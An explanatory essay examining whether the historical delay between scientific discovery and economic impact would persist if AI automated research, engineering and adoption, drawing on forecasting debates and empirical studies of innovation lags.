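# Would the delay between scientific discovery and economic impact persist if AI also automated engineering and adoption?

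## The objection from historical delays, and the reply to it

New technologies have often taken decades to change how people live and work. *Big tech transitions are slow* (2024), a post by Jason Crawford on his site Roots of Progress, gives the steam engine as an example. Thomas Newcomen built the first practical engine in 1712 to pump water out of mines. It burned so much fuel that it paid only where coal was cheap, and its back-and-forth motion suited pumps but not mills. More than fifty years passed before factories used engines widely, and about a hundred before steamships and locomotives appeared. Farmers were still ploughing with horses two centuries after Newcomen built his engine.

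The discovery-to-impact lag is the time from a scientific discovery to a measurable effect on output, health or daily life. Some AI forecasts predict when AI systems will be able to do scientific research and treat that date as the start of a transformed world. Critics answer that, because of this lag, the world may look much the same for decades afterwards. Defenders reply that people did most of the work that filled the historical delays, and that an AI able to do research could do that work too.

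### What the milestone covers

The science-automation milestone is the point at which AI systems can do the work of scientific research. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, described an influential version of it in *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* (2021). His "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement", or PASTA, is one or more AI systems that can automate "all of the human activities needed to speed up scientific and technological advancement". He reasoned that the supply of human minds limits innovation, and that AI systems would lift this limit because they can copy themselves and run at different speeds. Some of their ideas would be for building more and better AI systems, and he expected this loop to produce explosive progress even if the systems fell short of general human intelligence.

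His wording covers technology as well as science. The tasks he gives such systems include writing papers, planning experiments, drawing up blueprints and designing manufacturing processes. An AI that did all of this would already be doing both engineering and research. His examples do not include winning a regulator's approval or persuading a hospital to change its routines.

Karnofsky's earlier definition of transformative AI leaves room for a delay. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) defined it as AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. One way to qualify was for AI to do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that "ultimately" becomes known as the main driver of such a transition. Because "ultimately" sets no deadline, AI could meet this criterion decades before most people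 noticed a difference, so the world could change long after the date forecast for transformative AI. In 2021, however, Karnofsky wrote that PASTA could "lead quickly to something like digital people", meaning simulated human minds.

### Six stages from discovery to impact

To see what a delay consists of, it helps to divide the route from discovery to impact into stages:

- Invention: finding a new principle and building a first version that works.
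- Scale-up: turning a laboratory result or prototype into a process that works at commercial size.
- Manufacturing: building plants and supply chains, and producing in quantity.
- Regulation: proving to an authority that a product is safe enough, and obtaining permission to sell or use it.
- Complementary investment: spending on the equipment, skills, software and reorganisation that a technology needs before it pays.
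- Diffusion: the spread of a technology from its first users to most of those who could use it.

A technology need not pass through these stages in order, and many go back to invention several times. The causes of delay also differ from stage to stage. The Economist's *The AI boom* mentions that early steam engines were wasteful, a problem that more engineers would have helped to solve. It also cites the economic historian Robert Allen, who attributes the slow rise of British productivity during industrialisation to a shortage of capital for plants and machines. It is less clear that more engineers would have helped with that. More recent work, according to the same article, stresses the time that firms need to build up know-how.

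PASTA covers invention and the design side of scale-up and manufacturing, while a narrower milestone, at which AI runs only laboratory research, covers only invention. The choice between them greatly affects the argument that follows.

### The lag objection

The lag objection is the argument that the science-automation milestone misleads, because discoveries take decades to have economic effects. In premises:

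1. Discoveries have usually taken decades to have a measurable effect on output, health or daily life. (Empirical.)
2. Most of that delay arose after the discovery, between scale-up and diffusion. (Empirical, though it depends on what counts as the discovery.)
3. AI that automates research leaves the causes of that later delay in place. (Partly a claim about AI capability, partly a matter of how one defines research.)
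4. So the date of the milestone does not tell us the date of the impact. (Conclusion.)

Hardly anyone denies the weak reading of the conclusion, that some gap will separate the milestone from its effects. The strong reading is that the gap will last decades, as it used to. This requires a further assumption, not stated in the premises, that the later stages will continue at roughly their old pace.

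Crawford holds something close to the strong reading. Besides steam, he cites the electric motor, which inventors developed in the late 1800s but which transformed factory production only about fifty years later. To gain much from electricity, a factory owner had to do more than replace the steam engine with one large motor. The owner had to give each machine its own motor, replace equipment, and then rearrange the floor to follow the flow of materials instead of a central power shaft. Crawford concludes from such cases that the transition to an economy built on AI will probably take decades. He thinks its eventual effect could be large, and considers sustained double-digit growth a reasonable possibility. When a reader objected that knowledge now spreads in hours and that AI would itself speed up innovation, Crawford agreed that both would make this transition faster than earlier ones, but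 he still expected it to take decades.

Of his two cases, the electric factory supports the objection better than steam does. He gives five reasons why steam was slow: the engines could not produce rotary motion, they wasted fuel, they weighed too much, coal was a poor fuel, and farms eventually needed a different machine. Inventors dealt with nearly all of these problems through James Watt's separate condenser, high-pressure steam, refined oil and the internal combustion engine. The delay after 1712 therefore came largely from the need for more invention, which the milestone automates. In the electric factory, the motor already existed, and the delay came from rebuilding everything around it.

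Crawford also describes a different lag from the one that follows the milestone. His post is about the adoption of AI itself, and he bases his forecast partly on the weaknesses of AI in October 2024, such as little memory and little ability to plan or check facts. An AI with those weaknesses could not take over scientific research, so the time needed to fix them delays the milestone rather than lengthening the period after it. His description is also dated. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them.

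The roboticist Rodney Brooks puts more weight on adoption. His *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* distinguishes the years a research idea needs to reach a solid demonstration, the years a finished product needs to reach mass use, and the half-century or more it needs to reshape an economy. His most useful example is software, which costs almost nothing to copy. He finds that it still typically takes twenty years or more to spread, because some firms wait to see how others fare and some do not want to change how they work. Better research would not obviously speed up either group. However, Brooks draws on a long career and a handful of well-known technologies, and measurements across many technologies are a firmer guide to how long each stage takes.

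More recent evidence is mixed. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), medical AI that matches human diagnostic accuracy in research settings often needs another three to five years for regulatory approval, clinical integration and physician training. Coding assistants became common among software developers within one to four years of release. People have to learn to use both tools, so these examples are limited evidence about an AI that handles its own integration.

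### The reply

The reply starts from the same stages and makes a different claim about what fills them:

1. The stages after discovery also consist largely of skilled work, such as engineering, planning and the reorganisation of firms. (Empirical.)
2. AI able to do research could do that work as well. (A claim about AI capability, which also depends on what "able to do research" means.)
3. So the historical lag does not carry over to a world with such AI. (Conclusion.)

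The reply concerns full-chain automation, in which AI does the work of every stage from discovery to adoption. Several readers made the argument in comments on *Big tech transitions are slow with implications for AI*, the LessWrong copy of Crawford's post. One wrote that humans were the bottleneck in earlier transitions because they had to make the technology efficient and fit it into the economy. Another suggested that each integration of a new technology takes a certain number of engineer-hours, adjusted for competence. If AI supplies the hours for its own integration, the integration takes less calendar time.

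The researcher Tamay Besiroglu made a similar argument in *The Great Inflection?* (2023), his debate with the economist Matt Clancy. He argued that past automation replaced small segments of production and required many expensive, coordinated changes elsewhere. Human engineers had to design each machine and reorganise each factory around it. An AI that could do whatever a person can would take over many tasks at once and require fewer such changes. Developers could also expand it by buying more computing power, the supply of which grows much faster than the supply of engineers.

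*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that global research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while total AI cognitive labour is growing more than 500 times as fast as total human cognitive labour. It argues that once the AI total rivals the human total, a century's worth of technological progress could happen in less than ten years, and that a rapid expansion of industry would probably follow. This is a strong case that cognitive labour would become abundant, but it supports the reply only to the extent that a shortage of cognitive labour delayed engineering and adoption in the past.

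The reply is most open to attack on fixed time, the part of the delay that more workers or better thinking cannot shorten. In his debate with Besiroglu, Clancy lists causes of delay that have little to do with a shortage of skill. Crops take time to grow and diseases to progress, some raw materials are scarce, and builders need planning permission. He expects "a billion little bottlenecks", each of them minor, to add up and slow the economy. Chan and colleagues, who include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, take very fast AI progress seriously but grant part of this. In their 2026 paper on automating AI research, they concede that even AI superior to humans in general may not speed up technology much, because experiments, new supply chains and regulation take time. Besiroglu answers that researchers with vastly more cognitive effort available could run many experiments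 in parallel, design them better, and replace some with simulations. Clancy calls these hopes speculative, and on the evidence in their exchange he is right, though his own forecast that the bottlenecks will persist is also a guess.

Besiroglu gave a 65% chance that AI able to perform most or all of the tasks humans now perform would raise growth to at least ten times the average annual rate of the past century, for a decade or more. Clancy gave 10% to 20%. Both assumed the AI would have this capability, so most of the gap between their estimates must come from what they think takes up the time during the delays. By the end of their exchange, Besiroglu was defending a range of 25% to 75%. In a 2025 interview, the Dwarkesh Podcast's *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, Besiroglu compared talk of an "intelligence explosion" to calling the industrial revolution a "horsepower explosion", since raw power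 did surge but other changes may have mattered just as much.

The capability premise has a timing problem. Chan and colleagues expect that companies may automate AI research before most other work, because it is mainly digital and has many clear measures of success. Commissioning a chemical plant is less digital and harder to score. If AI masters research years before it masters plant engineering, people will still be doing the later stages when the milestone arrives, and the objection will apply until those stages are automated too. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of arguments about AI and growth, treats slow automation as one of the more compelling reasons to doubt an economic explosion, but judges the objection unlikely to succeed. It argues that slow automation would require a large gap in computing power and data between AI that starts to accelerate growth and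 AI that can run the whole economy.

AI may also need permission to do things it is able to do. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the forecasting literature, describes a "slow diffusion" position, which holds that regulatory approval, liability concerns and change management delay adoption however capable AI is. For example, an AI lawyer may draft a flawless application for a new drug and still have to wait for the regulator's decision.

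Even if both of its premises hold, the reply only gives a reason not to assume that delays would be as long as they were historically if AI automated every stage from discovery to adoption. Some of its supporters also want it to show that the new delays would be short, but that depends on how much of each stage consists of time automation can't shorten.

### The first effect and the full effect

Both arguments are framed as if "impact" had a single date. A reader of Crawford's post noticed this problem and asked what would count as the endpoint of the transition Crawford was forecasting.

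Newcomen's engine drained mines from the start, but its effect on the wider economy took far longer. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts, whose work the IMF (2025) summarises, found that steam's productivity gains came only after 1830, because the industries that used steam were at first too small a part of the economy to affect total productivity much. Engines took longer still to replace farm horses. The lag for steam was close to zero, more than a century, or about two centuries, depending on which of these effects one measures. The pattern may be common. AI Impacts, a group that studies the history of technology for clues about AI, suggests, without having checked rigorously, that the first version of a new technology almost always has very little practical value and that rapid improvement follows.

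Recent AI shows a similar split. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch, but *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* identified no effect on the economy as a whole. An optimist who cites the number of users and a sceptic who cites the missing productivity gains can therefore agree on the facts.

The two kinds of delay also depend on different stages. A first effect needs an invention that works, some production and sometimes a licence. The full effect usually also requires rebuilding workplaces and waiting for cautious users to adopt the invention. AI that shortened only the early stages could therefore bring many first effects forward by years while the full effects lagged well behind. For most medicines and machines, the full effect is what matters. Some harmful technologies are exceptions because they need no willing adopters. Chan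 and colleagues point out that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus copies itself and spreads unaided, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to each patient.

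## How long each stage has taken

Researchers have measured several parts of the route from discovery to impact, so we can check the lag objection's empirical premises against data. Very roughly, a research finding has taken four to ten years to reach a first product, depending on the industry, and an invention has taken two to seven decades to reach wide use. These ranges depend heavily on which events each researcher counted as the start and end.

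### From a research finding to a first product

The best-known figure for the early stages comes from Mansfield (1991), *Academic research and industrial innovation*. Mansfield surveyed research executives at a random sample of 76 major American firms in seven industries, including drugs, chemicals and metals, about the products and processes their firms had introduced between 1975 and 1985. About 11% of the products and 9% of the processes depended on recent academic research, meaning that without it the firms would have developed them at least a year later or not at all. For these, the average time from the academic finding to the first commercial introduction was seven years, ranging from 4.2 years for instruments to 8.8 for drugs and 9.8 for metals.

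Two of Mansfield's choices keep this average down. He counted only research from the fifteen years before a product's launch, which excluded longer lags, and some people in the drug industry thought this window was too short. When a product needed several findings, he measured the lag from the last one. An earlier study by Gellman, which Mansfield cites, had no fifteen-year limit and still found an average of 7.2 years for innovations from 1953 to 1973. The limit may therefore have had little effect, although the two samples differ in other ways.

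Mansfield also found that the lag was about 0.4 years longer for each extra billion dollars of a firm's annual sales. So the seven years may partly reflect how companies organise development, not just how hard the engineering was. A first sale is also not yet a large economic effect. Products of this kind launched between 1982 and 1985 brought in about $24 billion in 1985, or 3% of the sales of major firms in these industries.

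Patents offer an earlier end point than sales. *Tracing the Linkages Between Scientific Research and Energy Innovations* (Perrons, Jaffe and Le, 2020) measured the age of the scientific papers cited in energy patent applications from 1970 to 2015. In the most recent decade, the average gap between a paper and the patent application citing it was about eight years for clean energy and about eleven for fossil fuels and other "dirty" technologies. Only about 2.8% of the patents cited any scientific work that the researchers could trace, so these averages describe a small and unusually scientific group.

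Papers took longer to reach a patent than Mansfield's findings took to reach the market, probably because the delays were counted from different starting points. A patent may cite every relevant paper, including old ones, while Mansfield counted from the last finding a product needed.

The patent figures cover only direct citations. In *The dual frontier* (2017), Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones traced chains of citations between 4.8 million American patents and 32 million research articles. They connected 61% of the patents to an earlier article, typically through two to four links, for example when a patent cites another patent that cites the article. The science behind such an invention may be much older than anything its patent cites directly.

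### From research to productivity

Adams (1990), in *Fundamental Stocks of Knowledge and Productivity Growth*, compared the accumulated stock of academic research with the productivity of American manufacturing industries from 1949 to 1983. He found a lag of roughly 20 years between the appearance of research and its effect on the productivity of an industry that absorbed it. The lag was roughly 10 years for academic work in technology and roughly 30 years for science that reached an industry indirectly, through other industries.

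Of these measurements, Adams's is the closest to the discovery-to-impact lag in the objection, because it ends with an effect on output. But it is indirect, because Adams inferred the lag from a statistical relationship between research and later productivity and did not follow particular discoveries to market. Many other things changed in American manufacturing over those decades, and this method cannot separate all of their effects from the effect of research.

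Adams concluded that firms took far longer to search for knowledge and work it up than the development periods usually reported in studies of corporate research. News of the research seems to have spread much faster. A later study by Adams of how knowledge passes between firms found a lag of 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology, with academic science spreading even faster. If firms heard about relevant results within a few years, most of the 20-year lag came afterwards. An AI that could read every paper on the day of publication would then remove only a small part of the lag, unless it could also do the work that followed.

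### From invention to wide use

Inventions usually take a long time to come into wide use. Bayus, Kang and Agarwal (2007) describe an incubation period between the invention and its first commercial version, followed by an introductory period in which sales are low and few firms compete. Many new firms then enter, and sales start to grow. The incubation period varies enormously in length. Thomas Pratt and Michael Rieger patented the trash compactor in 1970, and it was on sale the following year.

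Rajshree Agarwal and Barry Bayus found that the entry of new firms explained when a product's initial period of low sales ended better than falling prices or any other factor they considered. *The Market Evolution and Sales Take-Off of Product Innovations* (2002) used a hazard model, which estimates how various factors change the chance that a market will take off in a given year. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *What Causes Markets To Take Off?*, the sample was 30 consumer and industrial products from the past 150 years, from sewing machines to CD players, all of which created successful new markets.

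Sales of a new product may take off after competitors enter the market because the first commercial versions are primitive and competitors improve them. If so, part of the delay after launch is spent on invention and engineering, which AI that automates research would presumably speed up. The evidence for this is suggestive at best. Firms may also enter a market because they expect sales to rise soon, in which case entry would come before the take-off without causing it.

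Energy technologies have some of the best records of the full path from invention to widespread use. *How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take?* (Gross, Hanna and colleagues, 2018) reviewed the histories of 13 successful innovations, including consumer products such as the car, the mobile phone and the video recorder for comparison. The time from invention to what the paper calls widespread commercialisation ranged from 20 years to almost 70. The researchers were surprised by how long the car took, and relate this partly to incomes and economic growth. The UK Energy Research Centre gives three to four decades as the typical time from early research to significant commercial deployment for energy technologies.

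Estimates of how long a technology takes to reach wide use depend heavily on how researchers define wide use, and they do not agree on a definition. Rogan's *How long does energy innovation take?* treats a technology as fully commercialised when it reaches 20% of total market capacity. The International Energy Agency projected how long several new technologies would take to go from a first prototype to 1% of the market in the first country to adopt them. Its projections ranged from 18 years to more than 100, according to Axios' *The long road to clean energy innovation* (2020). Other researchers, whom Gross and colleagues review, measure the time a technology takes to go from 10% to 90% of its eventual level of use.

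The measured lag depends heavily on what level of use counts as adoption. Adoption often follows an S-shaped curve, slow at first, then fast, then slow again as the market fills up. The standard model is the logistic curve, on which the logarithm of the ratio of users to non-users rises by the same amount each year. If a technology on this curve takes 30 years to climb from 10% to 90%, it takes about 22 years to get from 1% to 20%. Two researchers who agree on every fact about the technology could therefore report lags that far apart, if one counts it as adopted at 1% and the other at 20%.

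Some technologies have spread quickly. Gross and colleagues cite Benjamin Sovacool, who points to quick transitions such as nuclear power in France and improved cooking stoves in rural China. Arnulf Grubler and colleagues replied that cases like these generally involved a substitute for an older technology, a product with a track record in other markets, or large and obvious benefits to the user. Transitions took longer when several technologies, their infrastructure and the institutions around them all had to change. Both sides may be right about their own cases. The average time to spread therefore matters less to the lag objection than the kind of technology AI would discover. A new battery that fits existing cars should spread sooner than a fuel that needs its own pipelines.

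### From medical research to practice

People often say that medical research takes 17 years to reach patients. Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011), in *The answer is 17 years, what is the question*, looked for the evidence behind such claims. They found 23 papers that quantified a delay in developing health interventions. Few were comparable, because they measured different things and used different start and end points. The reviewers concluded that current knowledge of the delays was of limited use to people trying to shorten them.

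The agreement on 17 years is partly a coincidence. *How long does biomedical research take?* reports that three studies reached this number while measuring different, though overlapping, parts of the process. *From COVID-19 research to vaccine application* describes a group of studies that measured the time from the start of research to some form of adoption in clinical practice and found an average of about 17 years. It also discusses how a COVID-19 vaccine might take 17 months instead. An average of 17 years is compatible with very short delays in an emergency, and it does not show how much of the usual time was unavoidable.

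### From one country to the next

A technology can be widely used in one country and still be missing from most of the world. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) covers the spread of 15 technologies across 166 countries over the past two centuries. On average, a country adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. The lag varied considerably between technologies and countries, and was shorter for newer technologies.

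This average includes many poor countries, so it overstates the wait in the places that usually adopt first. On the other hand, it covers only the time until a technology reaches a country, and most people there may not use it until much later.

*Time to get ready*, a study of the early growth of energy technologies, found that the early phase was long outside the first markets as well, with signs of acceleration only in the regions that adopted last. Later adopters could copy existing designs, so a shortage of research is unlikely to explain the delay. Local suppliers, skills and rules may have had to develop again in each place.

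### Why the figures cannot be added up

These measurements can't simply be added together to form one timeline. The table shows which of the six stages from the previous section each one covers.

| Study | Clock starts | Clock stops | Stages covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perrons and colleagues | Publication of a cited paper | Patent application | Invention | About 8 years (clean energy), 11 (dirty) |
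| Ahmadpoor and Jones | Research article | Patent | Invention | Typically 2 to 4 citation links |
| Mansfield | Last academic finding needed | First commercial introduction | Invention to first manufacturing, and regulation where required | 7 years on average |
| Agarwal and Bayus | First commercial version | Sales take-off | Manufacturing, early diffusion, some further invention | Entry of firms best explains the timing |
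| Gross and colleagues | Invention | Widespread commercialisation | Late invention to diffusion | 20 to almost 70 years |
| Comin and Hobijn | Invention | Arrival in a country | Late invention to early diffusion | 45 years on average |
| Medical studies in Morris and colleagues | Start of research | Some adoption in clinical practice | Invention to early diffusion | About 17 years on average |
| Adams | Appearance of academic research | Effect on an industry's productivity | All six | Roughly 20 years, or 10 to 30 by type |

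Hardly any of the studies measure a single stage separately. Mansfield's 8.8 years for drugs, for example, include regulation, but his figures do not separate it from the chemistry. Similarly, Adams's 20 years include complementary investment but do not show how much of that time it took.

The intervals also overlap. Take an imaginary technology whose discovery happens in year 0. Someone builds a working invention in year 5, a firm first sells it in year 8, and it reaches wide use in year 40. Mansfield's method would give 8 years, from discovery to first sale. Gross and colleagues would get 35, from invention to wide use. The sum is 43 years, although the whole journey took 40, because the three years between invention and first sale count twice. In general:

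(discovery to sale) + (invention to wide use) = (discovery to wide use) + (invention to sale)

The overlap between real studies cannot be subtracted, because each study followed different technologies. Mansfield's data on drugs and metals are a poor guide to how long the inventions in the energy study spent in laboratories. For the same reason, subtracting Mansfield's 7 years from Adams's 20 does not show that diffusion took 13 years.

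The average delay is around a decade or less in studies that measure up to a patent or first sale, and mostly two decades or more in studies that measure up to wide use or an effect on productivity. This fits the objection's second premise, that most of the delay comes after the discovery, but it doesn't show which of the later stages is responsible.

### Three biases in the historical record

Most of these studies include only successes. Agarwal and Bayus chose products that created new markets, and Gross and colleagues chose innovations that had already reached wide use. Perrons and colleagues point out that much new knowledge never leads to a working device and that many devices never reach the market. The averages also exclude technologies that are still in development. Any that succeed after a very long delay will raise the average, so leaving them out probably makes the published lags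 too short.

The length of a lag also depends on which discovery it is measured from, and people usually choose that discovery after they know what it led to. Crawford's *When should we be surprised that an invention took “so long”?*, published by The Roots of Progress, mentions the gap of about fifty years between Michael Faraday's work on electromagnetism and the electrical systems of Edison and Westinghouse. A historian who started with Edison's 1879 light bulb could just as accurately report a lag of only three years before Edison's first commercial power station opened in New York. Nearly every technology has distant scientific ancestors, so a writer who wants a long lag can find one by going further back.

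Some of an AI scientist's findings would be the last missing piece of a product, such as a better coating for a battery that firms already make. Mansfield's seven years to a first sale is the natural comparison for these. Other findings would open a new field, as Faraday's did, and would need further discoveries before anyone could sell anything. But AI would also be making those discoveries, so the fifty years after Faraday would be a poor forecast of the wait.

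The historical figures also include years when nobody was working on the problem. Crawford argues that the delay depends on how many researchers there are, how much money they have, how quickly they communicate and how large the market is. Most inventors are busy with something else at any given time, and someone has to have the idea, decide to pursue it and find the resources. He gives penicillin as an example of a normal gap. More than a decade passed between Alexander Fleming discovering it in a mould and Howard Florey's laboratory developing it into a drug. For much of that time, very few people were trying to turn it into a medicine.

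The firms in Mansfield's survey estimated that, without the academic research, their products would have arrived at least nine years later on average. He attributes much of this delay to companies' weak incentive to do the research themselves, since it often seemed of no direct use to them or would also have benefited their competitors.

Abundant AI labour could most easily remove the idle years from the lag if a shortage of people caused them. More researchers would have made less difference where the cause was a missing market. Calendar time is also a poor measure of the time that cannot be shortened, because a ten-year gap may contain nine years of neglect and one year of experiments.

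### How long inventions waited after becoming possible

In 2026 Brian Potter, who writes the newsletter *Construction Physics*, tried to measure this kind of waiting directly by using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to estimate how much earlier someone could have made each of 190 inventions. According to Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026), most of them could not have come much earlier, and people tended to invent useful technologies quite soon after they became possible.

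The aeroplane is a typical case. It needed an engine with a lot of power for its weight, which existed from about 1880, so powered flight was feasible by the late 1880s at the earliest. The Wright brothers flew in 1903, some fifteen years later. A few inventions came very long after they first became feasible, including the stethoscope, general anaesthesia and reinforced concrete. Canning and the Jacquard loom, which wove patterned cloth automatically, were also quite late.

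If this result is right, inventors of the past overlooked few good ideas for very long. An AI that searched old knowledge for neglected inventions would find some, but it would have to speed up invention mostly by producing the missing engines, materials and theories sooner. The result covers only the period before an invention exists, so it isn't evidence that wide use follows quickly.

How long an invention "waited" depends on when we say it became possible. The Roots of Progress counts an invention as possible only once the components, materials and science exist and someone can sell the product at a price that people will pay. Working demonstrations of light bulbs and threshing machines did not meet this standard, because early bulbs burned out too quickly and early threshing machines kept breaking down. If we apply only the technical condition, we count from an earlier date and find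 longer waits, many of which disappear when we add the commercial condition.

The weakest part of Potter's method is that it relies on a language model, Claude, to judge when each invention first became possible. No record of these dates exists, so they can only be checked against people's judgement. Claude learned its history from accounts written by people who already knew how each invention turned out, and those accounts tend to present the actual route as the only one. If Claude repeats them, it may list a component as essential when inventors could have worked around it. This would put the date too late and make the wait look too short.

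Some dates are also likely to be too early, because a model could easily miss a requirement. Crawford was surprised that navies did not use flag signalling systems until the late 1700s, since flags are simple and the need was obvious. The historian Anton Howes then pointed out that sailors needed telescopes to read the flags at a distance, which makes the earliest possible date much later. Potter has published the full prompt and the output for each invention, so specialists can look for such mistakes. Until they have checked many of the dates, his overall pattern deserves more confidence than any single date.

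### Were the lags already shrinking?

Crawford thinks delays were getting shorter before AI. If so, steam engines and electric motors are a poor baseline even for a world without AI scientists. His rule of thumb is that it's unsurprising if a recent invention took many years to appear, one from the eighteenth or nineteenth century took several decades, and an earlier one took centuries. This is his impression from many case histories, and he offers no measurements. The rule also covers only the wait before an invention, so it is little evidence of how long inventions take to spread.

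The best evidence on diffusion is Comin and Hobijn's finding that countries adopted newer technologies faster. Such comparisons make adoption of recent technologies look somewhat faster than it is. A 20-year-old technology cannot yet have a recorded adoption lag of 60 years, so the slowest cases are missing from the recent data. Still, their study covers two centuries and many countries, and it is reasonable to expect a new technology to cross borders sooner than the 45-year average.

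The time from research to product shows no sign of having fallen between 1953 and 1985. Gellman's average was 7.2 years for 1953 to 1973, and Mansfield's was 7.0 for 1975 to 1985. Mansfield's 1998 follow-up, also titled *Academic research and industrial innovation*, repeated the survey with 77 firms for 1986 to 1994. The overall results were very similar to those of the first survey, but a summary on AcaWiki, a wiki for academic papers, reports that the time lag fell significantly.

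In clean energy, by contrast, Perrons and colleagues found that the average gap between a scientific paper and the patent that cited it rose from about five years in the 1980s to about eight. Some of the rise may be an artefact. They note that patent examiners can now find scientific papers more easily, and better search tools may also turn up older ones. But the data do not show the process speeding up, despite years of calls for faster energy innovation.

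Lags did not shrink uniformly. Adoption across countries became faster, while the time from science to technology fell in one set of surveys and rose in the energy patents. The energy result is some evidence against the view that abundant research labour would shorten every stage, because the world had far more researchers and computers in the 2010s than in the 1980s. But the extra researchers may have spread across more problems, and harder ones, so the effort behind each discovery may not have grown. Patent dates cannot settle this because they do not show how many people worked on each discovery.

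## What a delay consists of, and how far a partly automated chain speeds up

The historical records show roughly how long each stage took, but rarely why. To forecast how much of the lag would remain, we need to know what causes the delay in each stage.

### Five kinds of delay

Most of the time between a discovery and its impact falls under one of five headings:

- Skilled work: people are designing, testing, planning, writing software or training staff. More AI labour shortens this directly, provided that AI can do the work.
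- Waiting for money or attention: the work could go ahead, but nobody is paying for it or nobody has thought of it. Penicillin spent much of its first decade like this. AI labour would end the shortage of attention, but it shortens the wait for money only where wages were the main expense.
- Waiting for a missing prerequisite: the project needs something that does not exist yet, as the aeroplane needed a light and powerful engine. AI can help to create the missing piece, which then has to go through development and manufacturing of its own.
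- Fixed time: cells grow, concrete cures and patients complete a five-year follow-up. Better planning may still reduce the number of waits.
- Human consent: a regulator, customer, workforce or electorate has to agree. AI can prepare the case, but the people deciding may take as long as they did before.

A single delay often combines several of these components. In a drug trial, researchers write a protocol (skilled work), patients agree to take part (consent), the disease runs its course (fixed time) and an authority makes a decision (consent). Even if AI wrote a perfect protocol in a minute, most of the trial's length would remain. By contrast, a software project that takes three years because the team is small is almost entirely skilled work, so AI could shorten it to weeks.

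### Amodei's limits on intelligence

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, drew up a similar list from the opposite direction in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), by asking what would still hold back progress once intelligence was plentiful. He imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works at 10 to 100 times human speed. He suggests thinking about the marginal return to intelligence, the gain from adding a little more of it, as economists do for labour or land. Some projects may gain as little from another genius as an air force with no planes left gains from another pilot.

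Amodei names five limits: the speed of the outside world, the need for data, constraints from humans, intrinsic complexity and physical laws. The speed of the outside world corresponds to fixed time, constraints from humans to consent, and the need for data to a missing prerequisite. Particle physicists, for example, have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them, and he suspects smarter physicists would help mainly by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.

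Physical laws and intrinsic complexity mostly limit what anyone can achieve, even with unlimited time. For example, even a very powerful AI could forecast a chaotic system only slightly further ahead than people can. But complexity also adds to the delay indirectly, because researchers have to run an experiment whenever they cannot calculate the result.

Skilled work is absent from Amodei's list because he assumes that AI supplies it. He also leaves out waiting for money or attention, and in his argument about biology he treats past neglect as a reason for optimism. There he predicts that powerful AI would deliver the next 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. He reasons that a small number of discoveries, perhaps one a year, account for more than half of all progress in biology. Most are general tools, such as genome sequencing or the gene-editing technique CRISPR. He thinks that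 many more talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, for four reasons:

1. The same few people often make several of them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or lengthy experiments.
2. Many could have come years earlier. Biologists had known of CRISPR as part of the bacterial immune system since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes.
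3. Successful projects are often small and unpromising at first, so huge budgets cannot be the main requirement.
4. Most of the discoveries do not depend on one another, so AI could pursue many at once.

Amodei is very sceptical that AI could compress 100 years of progress into one, because some discoveries depend on earlier ones, and animal experiments and new instruments take time. Yet he is open to 1,000 years of progress happening in 5 to 10 years. The two views are consistent if each line of research has a minimum duration but there is no clear limit on how many lines can run at once.

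This argument relies heavily on CRISPR, a single case that stands out because the wait was so long. Brian Potter's estimates for 190 inventions suggest that most were made soon after they became possible. If biology follows the same pattern, there are fewer discoveries that could already have been made than Amodei supposes. Repeated success by the same people may also reflect well-funded laboratories as much as skill. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) add in *AI in Science* that the heads of AI companies have a financial reason for optimism, since bold forecasts help them raise money.

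Amodei still allows time for the later stages, including about a year to test and approve a drug that works very well. He argues that many trials are slow because the drugs barely work, so researchers need many patients to detect any benefit. He also thinks that existing limits would loosen over time. For instance, AI might develop laboratory methods that replace some animal experiments. He is less confident about economic growth than about medicine, because the economy involves more constraints from humans. So even in this optimistic account, the lag objection still partly applies outside medicine.

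### Adding up the stages

Suppose that the stages follow one another without overlap. Let Tᵢ be the old duration of stage i and sᵢ its speed-up factor, the old duration divided by the new one. The new total is:

T' = Σ (Tᵢ / sᵢ)

A hypothetical technology might need 5 years of invention, 10 of development and scale-up, 5 of manufacturing, 4 of regulation, 8 of complementary investment and 8 of diffusion, for a total of 40 years. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates. Each row of the table keeps the improvements from the rows above it.

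| Improvement | Total lag | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 years | 1 |
| Invention 10 times faster | 35.5 years | 1.1 |
| Development and scale-up 5 times faster | 27.5 years | 1.5 |
| Manufacturing 2.5 times faster | 24.5 years | 1.6 |
| Complementary investment and diffusion 4 times faster | 12.5 years | 3.2 |

AI that automated only invention would cut a 40-year delay by four and a half years, and making invention instantaneous would save only six months more. The lag objection is therefore strong against a milestone that covers only laboratory research. The reply to it also has support, because automating the full chain would cut the delay by more than two-thirds, even though no later stage would speed up as much as invention.

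Regulation still takes 4 years in every row, so its share of the lag grows from a tenth to about a third. Even if every other stage took no time, those 4 years would remain, so the overall speed-up could not exceed tenfold. Once the total is down to 12.5 years, shortening regulation becomes a higher priority than shortening invention. Halving the time for regulation would save 2 years, but eliminating what is left of invention would save only half a year.

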